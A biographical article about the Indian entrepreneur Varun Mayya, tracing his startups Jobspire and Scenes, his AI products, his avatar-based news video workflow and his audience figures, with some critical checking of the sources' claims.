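# Varun Mayya: Indian startup founder and AI video creator

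## Education and first companies, to 2018

Varun Mayya is an Indian entrepreneur and video creator from Bengaluru. He is best known for his short videos about AI news, which he posts on Instagram, where he had about 1.3 million followers in November 2026, according to the influencer database CreatorDB. He and Achina Mayya co-founded Aeos, a content and AI company. Their Instagram and YouTube channels together draw more than 100 million views a month, according to his author page at Penguin, his publisher.

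### Early coding, Manipal and SIZR

Mayya started coding at 11 and by his own account spent nearly ten hours a day at the computer. In an early 2016 interview with Katdare for the Indian engineering forum CrazyEngineers, published as *Jobspire Story*, Mayya recalled freelance design jobs, a YouTube channel with over half a million views, and video games built with raycasting, an old technique for drawing a three-dimensional scene from a flat map. According to the entertainment site MissMalini, he designed a game alone at 13. At 16 he started his first company, Aftershock Entertainment, with a British friend called James he had met online.

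He did not get into the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's most sought-after engineering colleges. He told Katdare that he never seriously tried to pass their entrance exam because he saw little point in memorising formulae once Google existed. He passed the test for Manipal Institute of Technology instead and studied computer science there.

Sources disagree on whether Mayya finished the degree. Katdare introduces him as a graduate, and the author biography in New Asian Writing's *Bloomsbury to Publish Pyjama Profit by Varun Mayya & Abhinav Chhikara* calls him a computer science engineer from Manipal. The Venture Catalyst's *Let's Get You A Job!*, a newsletter piece written years later, says that none of the founders of his next company has a degree yet. The newsletter gives no source and counts three founders where other accounts have four, so the earlier descriptions are more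 reliable, though neither proves that he graduated.

Mayya's first college business, at 19, was SIZR, which sold T-shirts. He and his friends sold first to their own class and then more widely. He said they took in nearly Rs 25,000, about $400 at the time. He thought that was too little for the effort and risk, and wanted to move into services.

Later in the same interview, though, he said that the group had made nearly Rs 30 lakh (3 million rupees) with SIZR and put most of it into their next company. Katdare's introduction attributes the whole sum to a T-shirt business, but if this figure and Mayya's earlier one for the shirts are both right, the shirts brought in less than 1% of the money. More likely, the SIZR name came to cover paid software and design work as well. The Venture Catalyst describes a services company that made T-shirts, websites and products for clients. In a newspaper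 interview, *'Pyjama Profit' author Varun Mayya talks about JobSpire, Avalon Voices and more* (Khan, 2021), Mayya was asked where his starting capital came from. He said that he and his friends had freelanced on Upwork (formerly oDesk), a website where clients hire freelancers by the project, and did not mention shirts.

### How Jobspire worked

That money went into Jobspire, a recruitment site for Indian startups. Mayya founded it with three college friends in August 2014, during his final year. He was chief executive and raised the funds. Kartik Luke Singh, who had been with him at SIZR, ran technology. Sandesh Kini ran product and operations, and Mohak Dhingra ran sales and marketing.

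The founders complained that the big job boards, Naukri above all, had gone stale. In TechStory's *Jobspire solves problem of DNA-matching a candidate to the startup* in 2015, they said startups also had a problem of their own, because several would offer the same salary for much the same role and a good candidate had no way to choose between them. The four knew little about the trade they were entering. Mayya told Katdare that it took more than 100 calls to recruiters to grasp the size of the market, and that the team changed its idea or business model 20 to 30 times in the first three months. An incubator in Delhi gave them a place to work, and they shared a small flat there over the winter break while their classmates were getting job offers.

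Employers had profile pages on the site with photographs of the office, the people who worked there and some trivia. Inc42's *Recruitment Platform Jobspire Lets Professionals “Window Shop For Jobs” Raises Funding* took its headline from this feature. The pages also served as advertising because people shared them on social networks, and some companies used theirs instead of a careers page.

The process had more steps for candidates. The team picked what it considered the top 22 startup roles and, with help from recruitment experts, wrote a five-minute challenge with no single right answer for each. In TechStory's example, an applicant for a data science job saw a graph of the revenues of the online retailers Flipkart and Amazon and was asked what could be inferred from it. The challenges were meant to show recruiters how a candidate thought, because Jobspire's own data suggested that recruiters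 spent under four seconds on a CV. Candidates could also record audio clips meant to replace the first interview.

Staff and software then sorted the applicants by experience and by how useful they were likely to be in their industry. By early 2016 this screening had up to four levels. Candidates who passed got a "Verified" tag that recruiters could see. The top 5% went into a premium database, which candidates could enter only by invitation or referral. Jobspire opened it only to companies it rated highly. It wanted strong candidates to get several good offers there and no random ones.

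In 2015 the company was testing a fee for each hire from the premium group, with a subscription as an easier fallback. It also paid the candidate who got the job 3% of their "cost to company", the Indian term for the full yearly value of a pay package. Someone hired on Rs 10 lakh would have received Rs 30,000. According to TechStory, the payment was an incentive for good candidates who would otherwise find work through their own contacts. It presumably also helped Jobspire learn about hires that employers might hide to avoid the fee. Jobspire had written software to detect hires, but having candidates report them to claim their payment was simpler.

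Neither TechStory nor Inc42 gives figures on whether people chosen through the challenges and clips did better in their jobs than people chosen by CV, the claim the design was based on.

### Funding, growth and sale

Jobspire announced a seed round of $262,000 in 2015. A seed round is a startup's first substantial funding from outside investors, usually in return for shares. Purvi Capital led the round through Ravi Srivastava, and the other investors included Willfly Ventures and Nikunj Jain of the startup Frankly.me. Mayya said that he and his co-founders pitched more than 200 times and eventually had to turn investors away. The Venture Catalyst gives the amount as Rs 1.7 crore (17 million rupees), which is the same sum at about 65 rupees to the dollar, roughly the exchange rate in August 2015. The money was for expanding the ten-person team and for the premium database. Kini expected to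 raise again within a year, but Inc42's *JustCode Acquires Online Job Recruitment Startup Jobspire*, which reviewed the company's history in June 2017, lists only this round.

The company reported its size on three occasions.

| | Seed round, 2015 | Early 2016 | May 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 91 | 330 | over 1,000 |
| Job seekers | – | over 22,000 | nearly 200,000 |
| Interviews | 18 a week | about 150 a month | – |
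| Placements | – | about 10% of people interviewed | over 1,000 |
| Reported by | Inc42 | Katdare | Inc42 |

These figures are all Jobspire's own claims. The early 2016 column is the most useful because we can calculate the number of hires from it. Ten percent of 150 interviews is about 15 hires a month, across 330 companies and 22,000 job seekers, which is very few for a business testing a fee per hire. Mayya also cited an internal estimate that over a million people had come into contact with Jobspire's offerings, but this shows almost nothing about recruitment.

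He said growth was 40% a month but didn't say what was growing, and it was probably not interviews. Eighteen interviews a week is about 78 a month, so interviews roughly doubled in the five or six months after the seed round, growing 12 to 14% a month.

The 2017 figure of over 1,000 placements would require a steep rise after that. If Jobspire had placed 15 people a month for its first 18 months, a generous assumption given that it arranged five interviews in the first, it would have placed 270. It would then have had to place the other 730 in the 15 months to May 2017, at nearly 50 a month, more than three times the earlier rate. This is possible with nine times as many job seekers on the site, but no monthly figures from the period confirm it.

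The buyer was JustCode, a New York company with a platform for practising and conducting coding interviews, run by the coding school TurnToTech. *JustCode Acquires Jobspire Technologies Pvt*, in Mergr's database of company deals, dates the purchase to 8 June 2017 and records no other acquisition by JustCode. The price is undisclosed, so it is unclear whether the investors made money. Mayya told Khan that he had two term sheets (preliminary sale agreements), one from a Mumbai company and one from New York. He was unsure which was better and took the New York offer because its value was slightly higher.

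Price differences between the two countries partly explain why an American buyer made sense. The founders told Inc42 that they sold their products to Indian companies for $200 to $500, while contracts in the United States ranged from $2,000 to $20,000. Indian employers also tended to hire in particular seasons, while American employers would hire at any time if there was a good case for it. The Indian market was also consolidating. The classifieds company Quikr bought Hiree, the rival whose web traffic Mayya had compared with Jobspire's, in June 2016, and another recruitment site was sold in the same week as Jobspire.

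Dhingra said at the time that Jobspire would continue operating in India while the two companies built a joint product. By February 2018, press coverage was calling Mayya Jobspire's former chief executive. He later told Khan that he definitely did not recommend running a funded startup while at college, and that he wished he had waited before raising money.

### *Pyjama Profit* and the Avalon Labs products

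He advised students to freelance first, and had already co-written *Pyjama Profit*, a short guide to earning a living from online freelance work, which Bloomsbury published in July 2018. His co-author, Abhinav Chhikara, was a designer who had also studied computer science at Manipal and who then led design at the education firm Unacademy. An Unacademy subsidiary later bought Mayya's community software, Scenes.

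The book tells beginners to learn a skill that clients already pay for, such as web development, design, content writing or marketing, and lists online courses for each. It then covers how to bid for projects, write proposals, show clients what the work is worth to them, send personal emails instead of mass ones, and manage an irregular income. It also warns that automation will force freelancers to keep learning new skills. A late chapter tells the story of Jobspire. Mayya explained the book's reasoning to MissMalini. Persuading people to start a company is hard, he said, and freelancing is a low-risk version of the same thing that shows people strangers will pay for what they can make.

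Reviewers on the book site Goodreads mostly liked *Pyjama Profit*, and about 45% of its 323 ratings are five stars. Two readers made fair complaints, one that the material on freelancing runs out after about 96 pages and the other that printed lists of online courses go out of date.

By then Mayya was running Avalon Labs, which the biography in New Asian Writing describes as a profitable holding company of 40 people with several businesses. Avalon also invested in other people's startups. Mayya later told MissMalini that he regretted this because a minority investor has no control and he found it boring. Three of his small products date from about this time.

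Calm India was a four-week online course in cognitive behavioural therapy, which treats depression and anxiety by changing the patterns of thought behind them. Amulya B (2018), in *Mental Health 101*, reported that it was one of several projects at Avalon Labs until the stress of running them all made it the priority. The course cost Rs 399, while a single session with a therapist could cost Rs 1,200. It included 13 videos narrated by an actor, audiobooks and a reference deck. Mayya's partner Shashank Udupa, a former investment banker, said that they made no profit on it and did not mean it to replace therapy. He based the label "science-backed" on a reading of more than 1,400 research papers. But the evidence he described to Amulya B was for computerised therapy in general, and he said it applied only if few people dropped out, which may be hard to achieve with a cheap course watched alone.

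Content Station sold custom writing and media. *Do you use Content Station?*, a page on the product-launch site Product Hunt, lists blog articles, newsletters, e-books, podcasts and videos, all "created by humans".

Enkidu was the most ambitious of the three. His Product Hunt profile, *Varun Mayya*, dates it to March 2018. It was meant to let a few people in different countries run a business together without registering a company. They would agree on each person's share of the revenue, and customers would pay through Enkidu's payment system, which would split each payment according to those shares and could hold some back in a common fund for expenses. Partners would vote on changes. If three partners held 50%, 30% and 20% and a majority agreed to admit a fourth at 10%, the software would cut each existing share by a tenth, to 45%, 27% and 18%, and apply the new split from the next payment.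 Enkidu would keep 0.5% of each transaction.

The startup news site FinSMEs described all this in an article that ends with an appeal to join a presale with a 40% bonus, so its talk of a trillion-dollar market is best read as advertising. The article also repeats the claim that transparent votes would make lawyers unnecessary. A vote can settle who gets what share, but not whether a partner did the promised work or who pays when a customer sues. Enkidu offered no protection against such lawsuits, since its projects had no legal existence apart from the people in them. Mayya acknowledged that this ruled out large companies for now and said Enkidu needed a jurisdiction that would give its projects legal status.

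## Avalon and Scenes, 2019 to 2023

By early 2020 Mayya had left the daily running of Avalon Labs to co-found AvalonMeta Ventures, an education startup, with Abhinav Arora and Shashank Udupa, his partner on Calm India. HrNxt (2020), an Indian recruitment news site, reported that the company described itself as a hybrid of an education company and a gaming company. Social media influencers taught practical subjects such as personal finance and design, and Mayya said he did not want to compete with firms that offered academic courses.

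AvalonMeta claimed 50 million impressions since a soft launch in December 2018. An impression is one showing of a post, so a single follower can account for hundreds. In May 2021, the company gave a more useful count: more than 200,000 people across all platforms, including 50,000 on Discord (Bhatla 2021, *Scenes By Avalon Raises Pre-Series A Funding Round*).

### From Discord to Scenes

Discord is a free chat service where anyone can open a "server", a private space divided into text and voice channels. Avalon's server let the audience talk to each other and to the founders.

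The founders had two reasons for building their own software. They worried about depending on Discord, which hosted Avalon's whole community and controlled the rules and features. They also expected a single shared space to become too noisy somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 users, and by 2021 Avalon's server had about 50,000. They therefore decided to let other creators and businesses run separate communities on the same software, which turned an in-house tool into a product they could sell.

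Scenes launched in March 2021. Two months later the company claimed 30,000 users, more than 1,000 live communities and 5 million minutes of voice chat. BW Disrupt's report (2021) has the same title as Bhatla's and much the same wording, so both probably come from one press release and neither confirms the other.

The averages are modest, at about 30 users per community and under three hours of voice chat per user over the two months. The company also said its daily and monthly active users were growing by 70 to 80% a month. If total users had grown at 70% a month, Scenes would have passed 140,000 by the end of August. Its launch page on Product Hunt, *Scenes by Avalon* (2021), dated 30 August, lists "over 50 thousand members", which implies growth of less than 20% a month. Growth may have been even slower, because the old Discord server also had 50,000 members and the page doesn't make clear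 which group it counts.

### What customers got

The first version was a free app for the public, released on 25 May 2021 according to Appfelstrudel, a site that tracks iPhone apps. The App Store description, which the site preserves, advertised the app as one place to do everything instead of switching between Clubhouse, Reddit, Zoom, Facebook Groups and Substack. New users could browse events by interest, set reminders for them and join communities, called Scenes. Anyone could start a Scene, divide it into channels, appoint moderators and open private channels to chosen members. Members talked in forums, in text chat, on live video or on an audio stage, where a few people speak to a listening audience. The app also recommended Scenes to users.

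Private messages, games and a shop were still marked "coming soon". The shop mattered most to the business because it would let creators earn money from their members. Later versions let them sell digital goods, take donations and charge for membership. *Scenes In-depth Pricing Details*, a page on the software directory SpotSaaS, also lists a "community coin", a currency for use inside one community.

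By then Scenes had become mainly a product for businesses. It called itself a "white-labeled Discord", according to its competitor Mighty Networks (2026), which published a comparison of their products. A Discord server always sits inside Discord's own app, listed with every other server the member has joined. White-label software carries the customer's name instead of the maker's, so a Scenes customer could have a website at its own address and a mobile app under its own brand.

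Mighty Networks liked the two-dimensional rooms where members could walk around and meet, and considered live events central to the product. Its main criticism was that Scenes had no proper course builder, so creators could teach live classes but had no good way to sell recorded lessons. Mighty Networks had an interest in finding faults, but this criticism is specific, and it helps explain the later sale to Graphy, whose main business was software for selling courses.

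The customer paid for the Scenes software, and the customer's members paid only if the customer chose to charge them. Mighty Networks lists a starting price of $99 for Scenes, compared with $49 for its own cheapest plan. SpotSaaS lists no free trial or fixed price for Scenes, only quotes on request. The two listings may date from different times, or one may describe a standard plan and the other a custom one.

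Scenes' publicity was mostly about creators, but the customers who reviewed it on the software site G2 were mostly organisations. *Graphy Community Platform Reviews & Product Details* lists the product under the name it took after the sale. One reviewer's company, which had more than 1,000 employees, had put its community inside four of its own apps and needed the Scenes team's help with only the first. The company used the product to keep clients, find new ones and sell them other products. Another reviewer supported a group of non-profits, a third was building a network of entrepreneurs, and a fourth, in staffing and recruitment, wanted a branded app because most members used phones. Reviewers praised the branding, the event stage and the support staff, but wanted better analytics and some changes to the interface. One disliked having to buy several white-label products. The average rating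 was 4.8 out of 5, but six reviews are too few to judge customers' views in general.

### Mayya's videos as a sales channel

All three founders made videos, which gave Scenes an audience before it had a product. People who found Avalon through a video could join the Discord server, and its members were a ready group to try the new app. The founders could also show prospective customers the large community they had already built.

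The Neon Show podcast made this link in the title of its 11 July 2022 interview with Mayya, *Leveraging YouTube Community To Build a 100 Cr SaaS Company*. SaaS, or "software as a service", is software that customers rent online. Rs 100 crore is a billion rupees, about $12.6 million at the time, but the title doesn't specify whether this was the company's value, its sales or a target. Yearly sales are the least likely, since Graphy, which bought Scenes a year later, had sales of only about Rs 18 crore in 2022.

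The three also appeared together on Raj Shamani's podcast, whose notes describe them as the builders of India's first and largest student community. A student audience is useful for filling a free app, but less obviously so for selling software to a company with 1,000 employees. Some of the students' employers, and other creators, would have seen the videos too, but there are no figures on how many paying customers Scenes gained this way.

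### Funding

The largest disclosed investment came before Scenes existed. In February 2020, HrNxt reported that AvalonMeta had raised $420,000, about Rs 3 crore, in a round led by Preeplays, a blockchain gaming company. Two of the other investors had earlier ties to Mayya. Purvi Capital had led Jobspire's seed round, and Abhinav Chhikara had co-written *Pyjama Profit* with him. Avalon Labs promised up to $250,000 more without taking shares.

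The second round, in May 2021, was for Scenes. The company called it a pre-Series A, a round between the seed stage and the first large investment by venture funds, and did not disclose the amount. Bhatla names nine investors, four of them individuals: Kunal Shah of the payments company Cred, Unacademy's chief executive Gaurav Munjal, Kalyan Krishnamurthy of Flipkart, and the comedian and YouTuber Tanmay Bhat. The other five were Tanglin Ventures, Better Capital, Whiteboard Capital, iSeed Ventures and Blume Founders Fund.

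Reports of the 2023 sale gave a much smaller figure. According to siliconindia's *Unacademy's Graphy acquires Scenes, a Gaurav Munjal-backed creator community platform* (2023), Scenes had raised "about $50,000" in a seed round. The number probably comes from a funding database. Startup Intros' *Seed funding round for AvalonMeta Ventures raising $50K in May 2021* (2021) lists the same amount as the company's only round, so it omits the $420,000. The figure is also hard to believe as the total for May 2021. Split among nine investors, $50,000 would be about $5,600 each, which is very little for the five that were investment funds. It may be one investor's contribution, or the part of the round that the company had to report. Scenes' backers therefore put in at least $420,000 and probably much more, but the full amount is unknown.

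### One business, several names

Reports use the Avalon names loosely, and some treat them as one company. The table separates them as far as the evidence allows.

| Name | What it referred to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Avalon Labs | Mayya's earlier holding company, which invested in technology companies and sold them services | HrNxt, which calls it AvalonMeta's parent |
| AvalonMeta Ventures Pvt. Ltd | The Indian company that raised money in 2020 | HrNxt |
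| Avalonmeta Ventures Pte | A holding company for Scenes in Singapore | siliconindia |
| Avalon | The community on social media and Discord | Bhatla |
| Scenes, Avalon Scenes, Scenes by Avalon | The software, from March 2021 | Bhatla, Raj Shamani |

This resolves most of the conflicts over dates and places. HrNxt and Bhatla date Avalon to 2018. Inc42's *Unacademy’s Graphy Acquires Scenes To Strengthen Creator Offerings* (2023) has the founders starting Avalon Meta in 2019, and siliconindia has them founding Scenes in 2021. The community fits the 2018 date, and the software fits 2021. HrNxt and Inc42 may differ by a year because one counts from the soft launch in December 2018 and the other from the start of regular business, but neither article gives a reason for its date.

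The startup worked from Bengaluru and had a holding company in Singapore. Many Indian startups have done this because foreign investors often find it easier to buy shares in a Singapore company.

Ownership is less clear. HrNxt described Avalon Labs as the parent in 2020, before Scenes and its new investors, and siliconindia mentions only the Singapore company. Some press reports still called Mayya the head of Avalon Labs in May 2024, almost a year after the sale. Graphy may have bought Scenes and left Avalon Labs with him, or reporters may have repeated an old job title.

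### The sale to Graphy

Graphy announced on 21 June 2023 that it had bought Scenes. Some later accounts date the sale to early 2023. The two sides may have agreed terms before June, but the press coverage all follows the June announcement, and Entrackr (2023), which obtained an email to Scenes' staff, still described the purchase as about to happen. The email came from Mohammad Usaid, whom Entrackr calls a co-founder. Other reports name only Mayya, Udupa and Arora as co-founders, so Usaid may have received the title later.

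Neither side disclosed the price. Graphy's chief executive, Sumit Jain, said the purchase would strengthen the company's position in the creator economy and help educators build online businesses. Usaid told staff that several larger education software companies had shown interest, and that Graphy would bring resources, expertise and access to educational content. Mayya said that Scenes' "product and customers could not have found a better home". The two products fit together because Scenes had no course builder but offered a place for students to talk, which Graphy's course sellers needed.

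The buyer's owners were also among the sellers. Munjal ran Unacademy, which owned Graphy, and he and his co-founder Roman Saini had invested in Scenes. Siliconindia reports that Blume Ventures had also backed both companies. Such purchases are common because existing investors know a startup well, but those investors benefit from a high price as sellers and a low one as buyers. Outsiders can't judge whether the other shareholders did well without knowing the price.

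Unacademy lost Rs 2,848 crore in the financial year to March 2022, 85% more than the year before and nearly four times its revenue. Inc42 reported that the company had dismissed nearly 2,000 people since the start of 2022. It still had more than Rs 2,100 crore in the bank, and Graphy was one of its healthier businesses, with an operating profit in December 2022. Graphy had paid $25 million for the course software company Spayee in October 2021, when money was easy to raise. It seems unlikely that Graphy paid a similar price for Scenes in 2023, when its yearly sales were about Rs 18 crore and its parent was cutting jobs.

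### After the sale

In 2022, while Scenes was still running, Mayya co-founded Aeos, where he did his later work. Inc42, Entrackr and siliconindia do not report how many people worked at Scenes or how many moved to Graphy.

Graphy renamed the software Graphy Community Platform and kept selling it for a time. By December 2024, a user on the forum of Jatra, a rival community platform, had written that Graphy was shutting Scenes down and asked about moving to Jatra. In the discussion, *Can Jatra be an alternative to Scenes community platform by Graphy?* (2024), Jatra's founder, Kaustubh Katdare, said he had heard rumours of a shutdown and had spoken with a community owner who had more than 150,000 members and wanted to leave Scenes.

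Katdare had interviewed Mayya about Jobspire in 2016 and wrote that he admired Scenes' founders for having run a community themselves. In his article *A Reliable Alternative to Graphy* (2024), he argued that they had added too many features too quickly and that Graphy, whose main interest was courses, then stopped actively managing the product. Another member of Jatra's forum agreed about the features and called the interface cluttered, but several G2 reviewers had asked for more features, such as a dark mode and a public view. Katdare was trying to win Scenes' customers, so both of his claims need some caution. He also wrongly thought that Unacademy had bought Scenes and passed it to Graphy, and that the coaching company Allen was buying Unacademy.

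The buyer was upGrad, another Indian education company. According to Outlook Business, it completed the purchase on 1 September 2026 for just over $200 million, about 94% below Unacademy's 2021 peak valuation. Bar & Bench's *upGrad acquires Unacademy for $206 million* (2026) reported that upGrad paid mainly in its own shares and that Unacademy would eventually merge into upGrad. Startup Centrum's *Acquisition* lists Graphy among Unacademy's businesses at the time of the deal, so upGrad probably now owns whatever remains of Scenes.

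None of these three reports mentions Scenes, and it is unclear whether anyone can still buy it. Mighty Networks updated its comparison in April 2026 and still gave a price for Scenes, but it also called Scenes "a new player" five years after the launch, so much of the text is probably old. Graphy has not confirmed a closure in any of this coverage. The forum posts of December 2024 are the latest direct evidence from people trying to use or replace the software.

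## The move into AI news and how the videos are made

Mayya was still running Scenes when AI became his main subject. He had made videos about business and startups for years, and has said that he spent six years stuck near 100,000 followers. He credits the change to two OpenAI products: DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to everyone in September 2022 and released ChatGPT on 30 November.

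The dates of his other work fit this account. In February 2022 he launched *Community Masters*, a 377-page guide to building online communities, according to his Product Hunt profile. By 10 December he was commenting on ChatGPT in the Canadian press. In *ChatGPT*, an explainer for Global News, Lavery (2022) introduced him as someone who had been building software for ten years and quoted him comparing the moment to the 1990s, when people were unsure whether the internet was "a thing".

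His channel had covered AI before, though. *YouTube channel tips*, an article by Faisal probably from November 2022, quotes Achina Mayya as saying that Varun had spent six years making videos about "businesses, AI, tech, and start-ups". AI probably became his main subject because of ChatGPT.

### God In A Box, AlphaCTR and AutoCodePro

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Mayya announced a test version of his first AI product, God In A Box. It let people use GPT-3.5, a language model similar to the one behind ChatGPT, by sending WhatsApp messages, without a new app or an OpenAI account. He chose WhatsApp over Telegram because he believed it had more daily users than any other app.

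Gupta's *Send a Hello To 'God In A Box'* reported that new users got ten free messages and then paid $6 a month. The entry *God In A Box* in Future Tools, a directory of AI products, lists 40 free messages a month, so the terms probably changed. ChatGPT was free, so subscribers were paying for convenience. The bot started the conversation afresh after ten minutes without a message.

Mayya said that the test version of God In A Box was getting 1,000 users an hour, and that people had told him how powerful it was to have a lawyer, a doctor and a writer in their pockets. In the same article that quoted Mayya on ChatGPT, Katrina Ingram of the consultancy Ethically Aligned AI warned that people might take ChatGPT's answers as authoritative and accurate when they were not. God In A Box's advertising encouraged that mistake by promising "God-level advice" on subjects from wound care to philosophy.

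Reviews of *God In A Box* were mixed. According to Product Hunt's AI-written summary, some users liked the idea, while others complained about customer service or found the name offensive. The directory Future Tools put a warning on the product's entry that covers attempts to game the site's voting system, poor customer reviews and "shady practices". It did not specify which of these applied and said that it was still reviewing the product, so the warning is not a finding of misconduct.

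The next product, AlphaCTR, made thumbnails, the small pictures people click to open a YouTube video. CTR stands for click-through rate, the share of people who click on something after seeing it. The tool began as CTRHero, which the AI researcher Anand Ahuja launched in March 2023 as "an AI to replace Thumbnail Artists". Designers were furious, and some threatened Ahuja with violence, according to Rest of World's *AI comes for YouTube’s thumbnail industry*. Ahuja soon sold the core technology, though he said the reaction was not his main reason.

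Mayya bought it and relaunched it under the new name. Product Hunt's *AlphaCTR* (2023) dates the launch to 15 June, when it ranked third among the day's new products. The page describes a tool that takes a few clicks to produce many versions of a thumbnail or advertising image to choose from.

Mayya told Rest of World that summer that AlphaCTR had 30,000 sign-ups but admitted it was "not a runaway success". Users complained that it struggled with text and with putting two faces in one picture. The French thumbnail designer Calvin Lorin said someone on the freelance site Fiverr could do better for $5. Mayya replied the results would improve. He said his team had trained the tool on 75,000 images so far, and people should imagine it after 750,000. The team also planned to replace the general image generator it was built on. Ahuja had described CTRHero as trained on millions of thumbnails, and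 the article does not explain the difference.

Mayya responded to concerns about designers' jobs by saying that "somebody's going to build the tool" whether creators liked it or not. That may well be true, but it does not answer the objection that Edd Coates, a British designer in the games industry, made to image generators in general. Coates said that they learn from artists' work and then replace the same artists.

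Ahuja, who stayed on as an adviser, had low expectations of the business. He compared his shares in AlphaCTR to owning part of a project from a hackathon, a short software-building contest. He also said that neither he nor Mayya wanted to compete in the long term with Midjourney, a popular image generator.

AutoCodePro was for people who had an idea for an app but no code. It wrote the code for a mobile app, web app or Chrome browser extension from the user's description. The user could then publish or change the code, according to Future Tools' *AutoCode Pro*. That entry has no date or test results, so AutoCodePro is weaker evidence than the other two products for when Mayya changed direction.

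### How the avatar videos are made

In January 2026, Mayya described how he makes his short news videos. He starts with a news item and a voice note giving his view of it, which are turned into a script in his speaking style. Accounts differ on who writes the scripts. The trade publication Storyboard18 reported in 2025 that Mayya wrote them and left the performance to his digital double, while a post on the startup forum Medial claimed that he used ChatGPT to write them. The voice note allows for something in between, since the opinion can be his even if he does not write the sentences.

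The script then goes through ElevenLabs, a service that copies voices. A customer uploads recordings of a speaker, and the software builds a synthetic voice that can read any text aloud in a similar tone and accent. These voices often mispronounce unfamiliar words, which is a nuisance in videos full of Indian names and new products. The usual fix is to respell the word as it sounds, for example "Pitch-eye" for Pichai, and generate the line again. Customers can also save respellings for later use.

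Once the audio is finished, Mayya's team can use HeyGen, another online service, which makes an avatar from footage of a real person and moves its lips and face to match the soundtrack. The team can also use an existing video model that has had extra training on a small set of recordings of Mayya, so that it copies his face and manner more closely. The Medial post names a different avatar service, Synthesia, but Mayya's own description is the better source.

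In the last step, editors split the one-minute video into pieces, edit them and rejoin them, presumably so that several people can work at once. If one editor needed half an hour to add captions, clips and sound, six editors each editing ten seconds of video could finish in about five minutes.

Mayya claims the whole process takes under ten minutes, though nobody has timed it independently. A process that short leaves little time to check a story. The speed seems to help him post early more than it helps him post often. CreatorDB counted 5.4 Instagram posts a week in November 2026, which would take less than an hour a week at ten minutes each.

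His first avatar was much cruder. It used Wav2Lip, free software that researchers in Hyderabad released in 2020. Wav2Lip redraws the mouth in an existing video to match a new soundtrack. The head, eyes and hands still move as they did in the original video, so the gestures may not suit the new words. The mouth can also look blurry because the software works on a low-resolution image of the face.

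Avatars have since become cheap. Storyboard18 put the cost of making an avatar of a real person at Rs 3,000 to 4,000, less than $50, so the avatar alone gives Mayya little advantage over other creators. In the same article, Rasshi Agarwal, founder of Megalodon, predicted that most leading creators would use avatars to speak for them within a year. Mayya, however, later returned to filmed vlogs, in which he can visit places and react to the people there, as an avatar can't.

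### Aevy TV's slower method

Aevy TV spends far longer on each video. Varun and Achina Mayya started the channel in June, most likely in 2022, and Faisal interviewed Achina about five months later. The article doesn't give the year, but Faisal calls Varun the chief executive of Scenes, which Graphy bought in June 2023, and the Mayyas also co-founded Aeos in 2022.

The whole team of ten chose the topics. They came up with about 20 and estimated how many people each title would appeal to. They called this a TAM analysis, after the business term "total addressable market", which means everyone who might buy a product. A topic also needed a useful insight that would surprise viewers, which the team called the "Red Pill". One result was *How Sadhguru Makes Money!*, about the business side of a famous Indian spiritual teacher. The team made a few exceptions, such as videos on Marvel films and Korean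 pop music, because they would be fun to shoot.

Each video ran for 10 to 15 minutes and took a week to ten days to make. Most starred Achina, and they included comic sketches and a closing song. The team used virtual production, in which performers act in front of computer-generated scenery. Per minute of finished video, this took roughly 70 to 140 times as long as Mayya's ten-minute news process, counting nights and weekends. The extra time makes sense because news is out of date within days, while an explanation of how a company makes money can attract viewers for years.

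The team first assumed that a big channel had to be in Hindi. But none of them spoke it very fluently, and Think School, another Indian channel in English, already had 2 million subscribers.

Aevy TV gained nearly 200,000 followers and nearly 10 million views in its first five months. Varun says he had previously been stuck at about half that many followers for six years. His existing viewers may have helped the new channel get started, so its growth may not be due entirely to the production method.

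### Followers and views

Counts for the Mayyas' channels come from different years and different kinds of source. The table puts the dated ones in order.

| Date | Account | Followers | Total views | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About November 2022 | Aevy TV, YouTube | nearly 200,000 | nearly 10 million | Faisal |
| August 2023 | Overpowered, YouTube | over 100,000 | – | Rest of World |
| 10 May 2025 | Varun Mayya, YouTube | 874,000 | 264.8 million | vidIQ |
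| 8 June 2025 | Varun Mayya, YouTube | 889,000 | 272.8 million | vidIQ |
| 17 November 2026 | Varun Mayya, Instagram | 1,287,032 | – | CreatorDB |

Mayya hosted the channel Overpowered with Tanmay Bhat, the comedian who had invested in Scenes. Rest of World reported that Mayya used only AI-generated thumbnails for the channel.

The figures for his main channel come from *Varun Mayya YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), a page by vidIQ, which tracks YouTube accounts. Mayya opened the channel in October 2013 and had posted 904 videos by June 2025, with an average of about 300,000 views each. If his 100,000 followers before the turn to AI were on YouTube, the channel grew almost ninefold in under three years. The videos averaged 10.6 minutes, so the channel did not simply copy his one-minute news posts on Instagram.

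vidIQ also estimates that the channel earned $40,200 to $120,500 in a month. This is only the number of views multiplied by a low and a high standard rate, about $5 and $15 per thousand, and reveals nothing about what YouTube paid him.

The monthly views are more useful because they help check the larger claims about his reach. The main YouTube channel drew about 8.1 million views in the 30 days to 8 June 2025. The Medial post credits his AI clone with over 60 million a month, and Penguin's author page gives more than 100 million for Varun and Achina's Instagram and YouTube channels together. Most of those views must come from Instagram or their other channels. At his 2026 rate of about 23 Instagram posts a month, Varun would need more than 2 million views per post to make up the rest of the 60 million. That is possible for an account of his size, but neither vidIQ nor CreatorDB confirms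 it.

His Instagram account has nearly stopped growing. According to CreatorDB, it gained about 13,000 followers, or 1%, in the year to November 2026, and lost 772 in the last week. It also gained about 13,000 over the last 90 days, which suggests no net growth in the nine months before, unless CreatorDB's records for the account start late. But his followers are fairly active. About 2.9% of them respond to a typical post, compared with a median of 1.5% for similar accounts.

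### The Sundar Pichai interview

The best-documented sign of Mayya's reach is his interview with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in May 2024. They spoke for about ten minutes around the time of Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference, which Mayya jokingly called the "AI Coachella" after the music festival. Benzinga (2024) reports that they met at Google's headquarters.

Mayya told Pichai that a whole industry in India coaches young people for job interviews at the FAANG companies (Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Netflix and Google). He felt that many smart students were neglecting the fundamentals and asked how they could get out of the "competitive exam" mindset. His concern went back to his own engineering entrance exams.

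Pichai answered that "real success comes from understanding things in a deeper way". He illustrated this with a scene from *3 Idiots*, a popular Hindi film about engineering students. As he remembered it, Aamir Khan's character has to define a motor. Pichai said that one kind of answer merely describes a motor, while another shows that the student understands it. Engineers with that understanding can move to a new technology when the old one changes.

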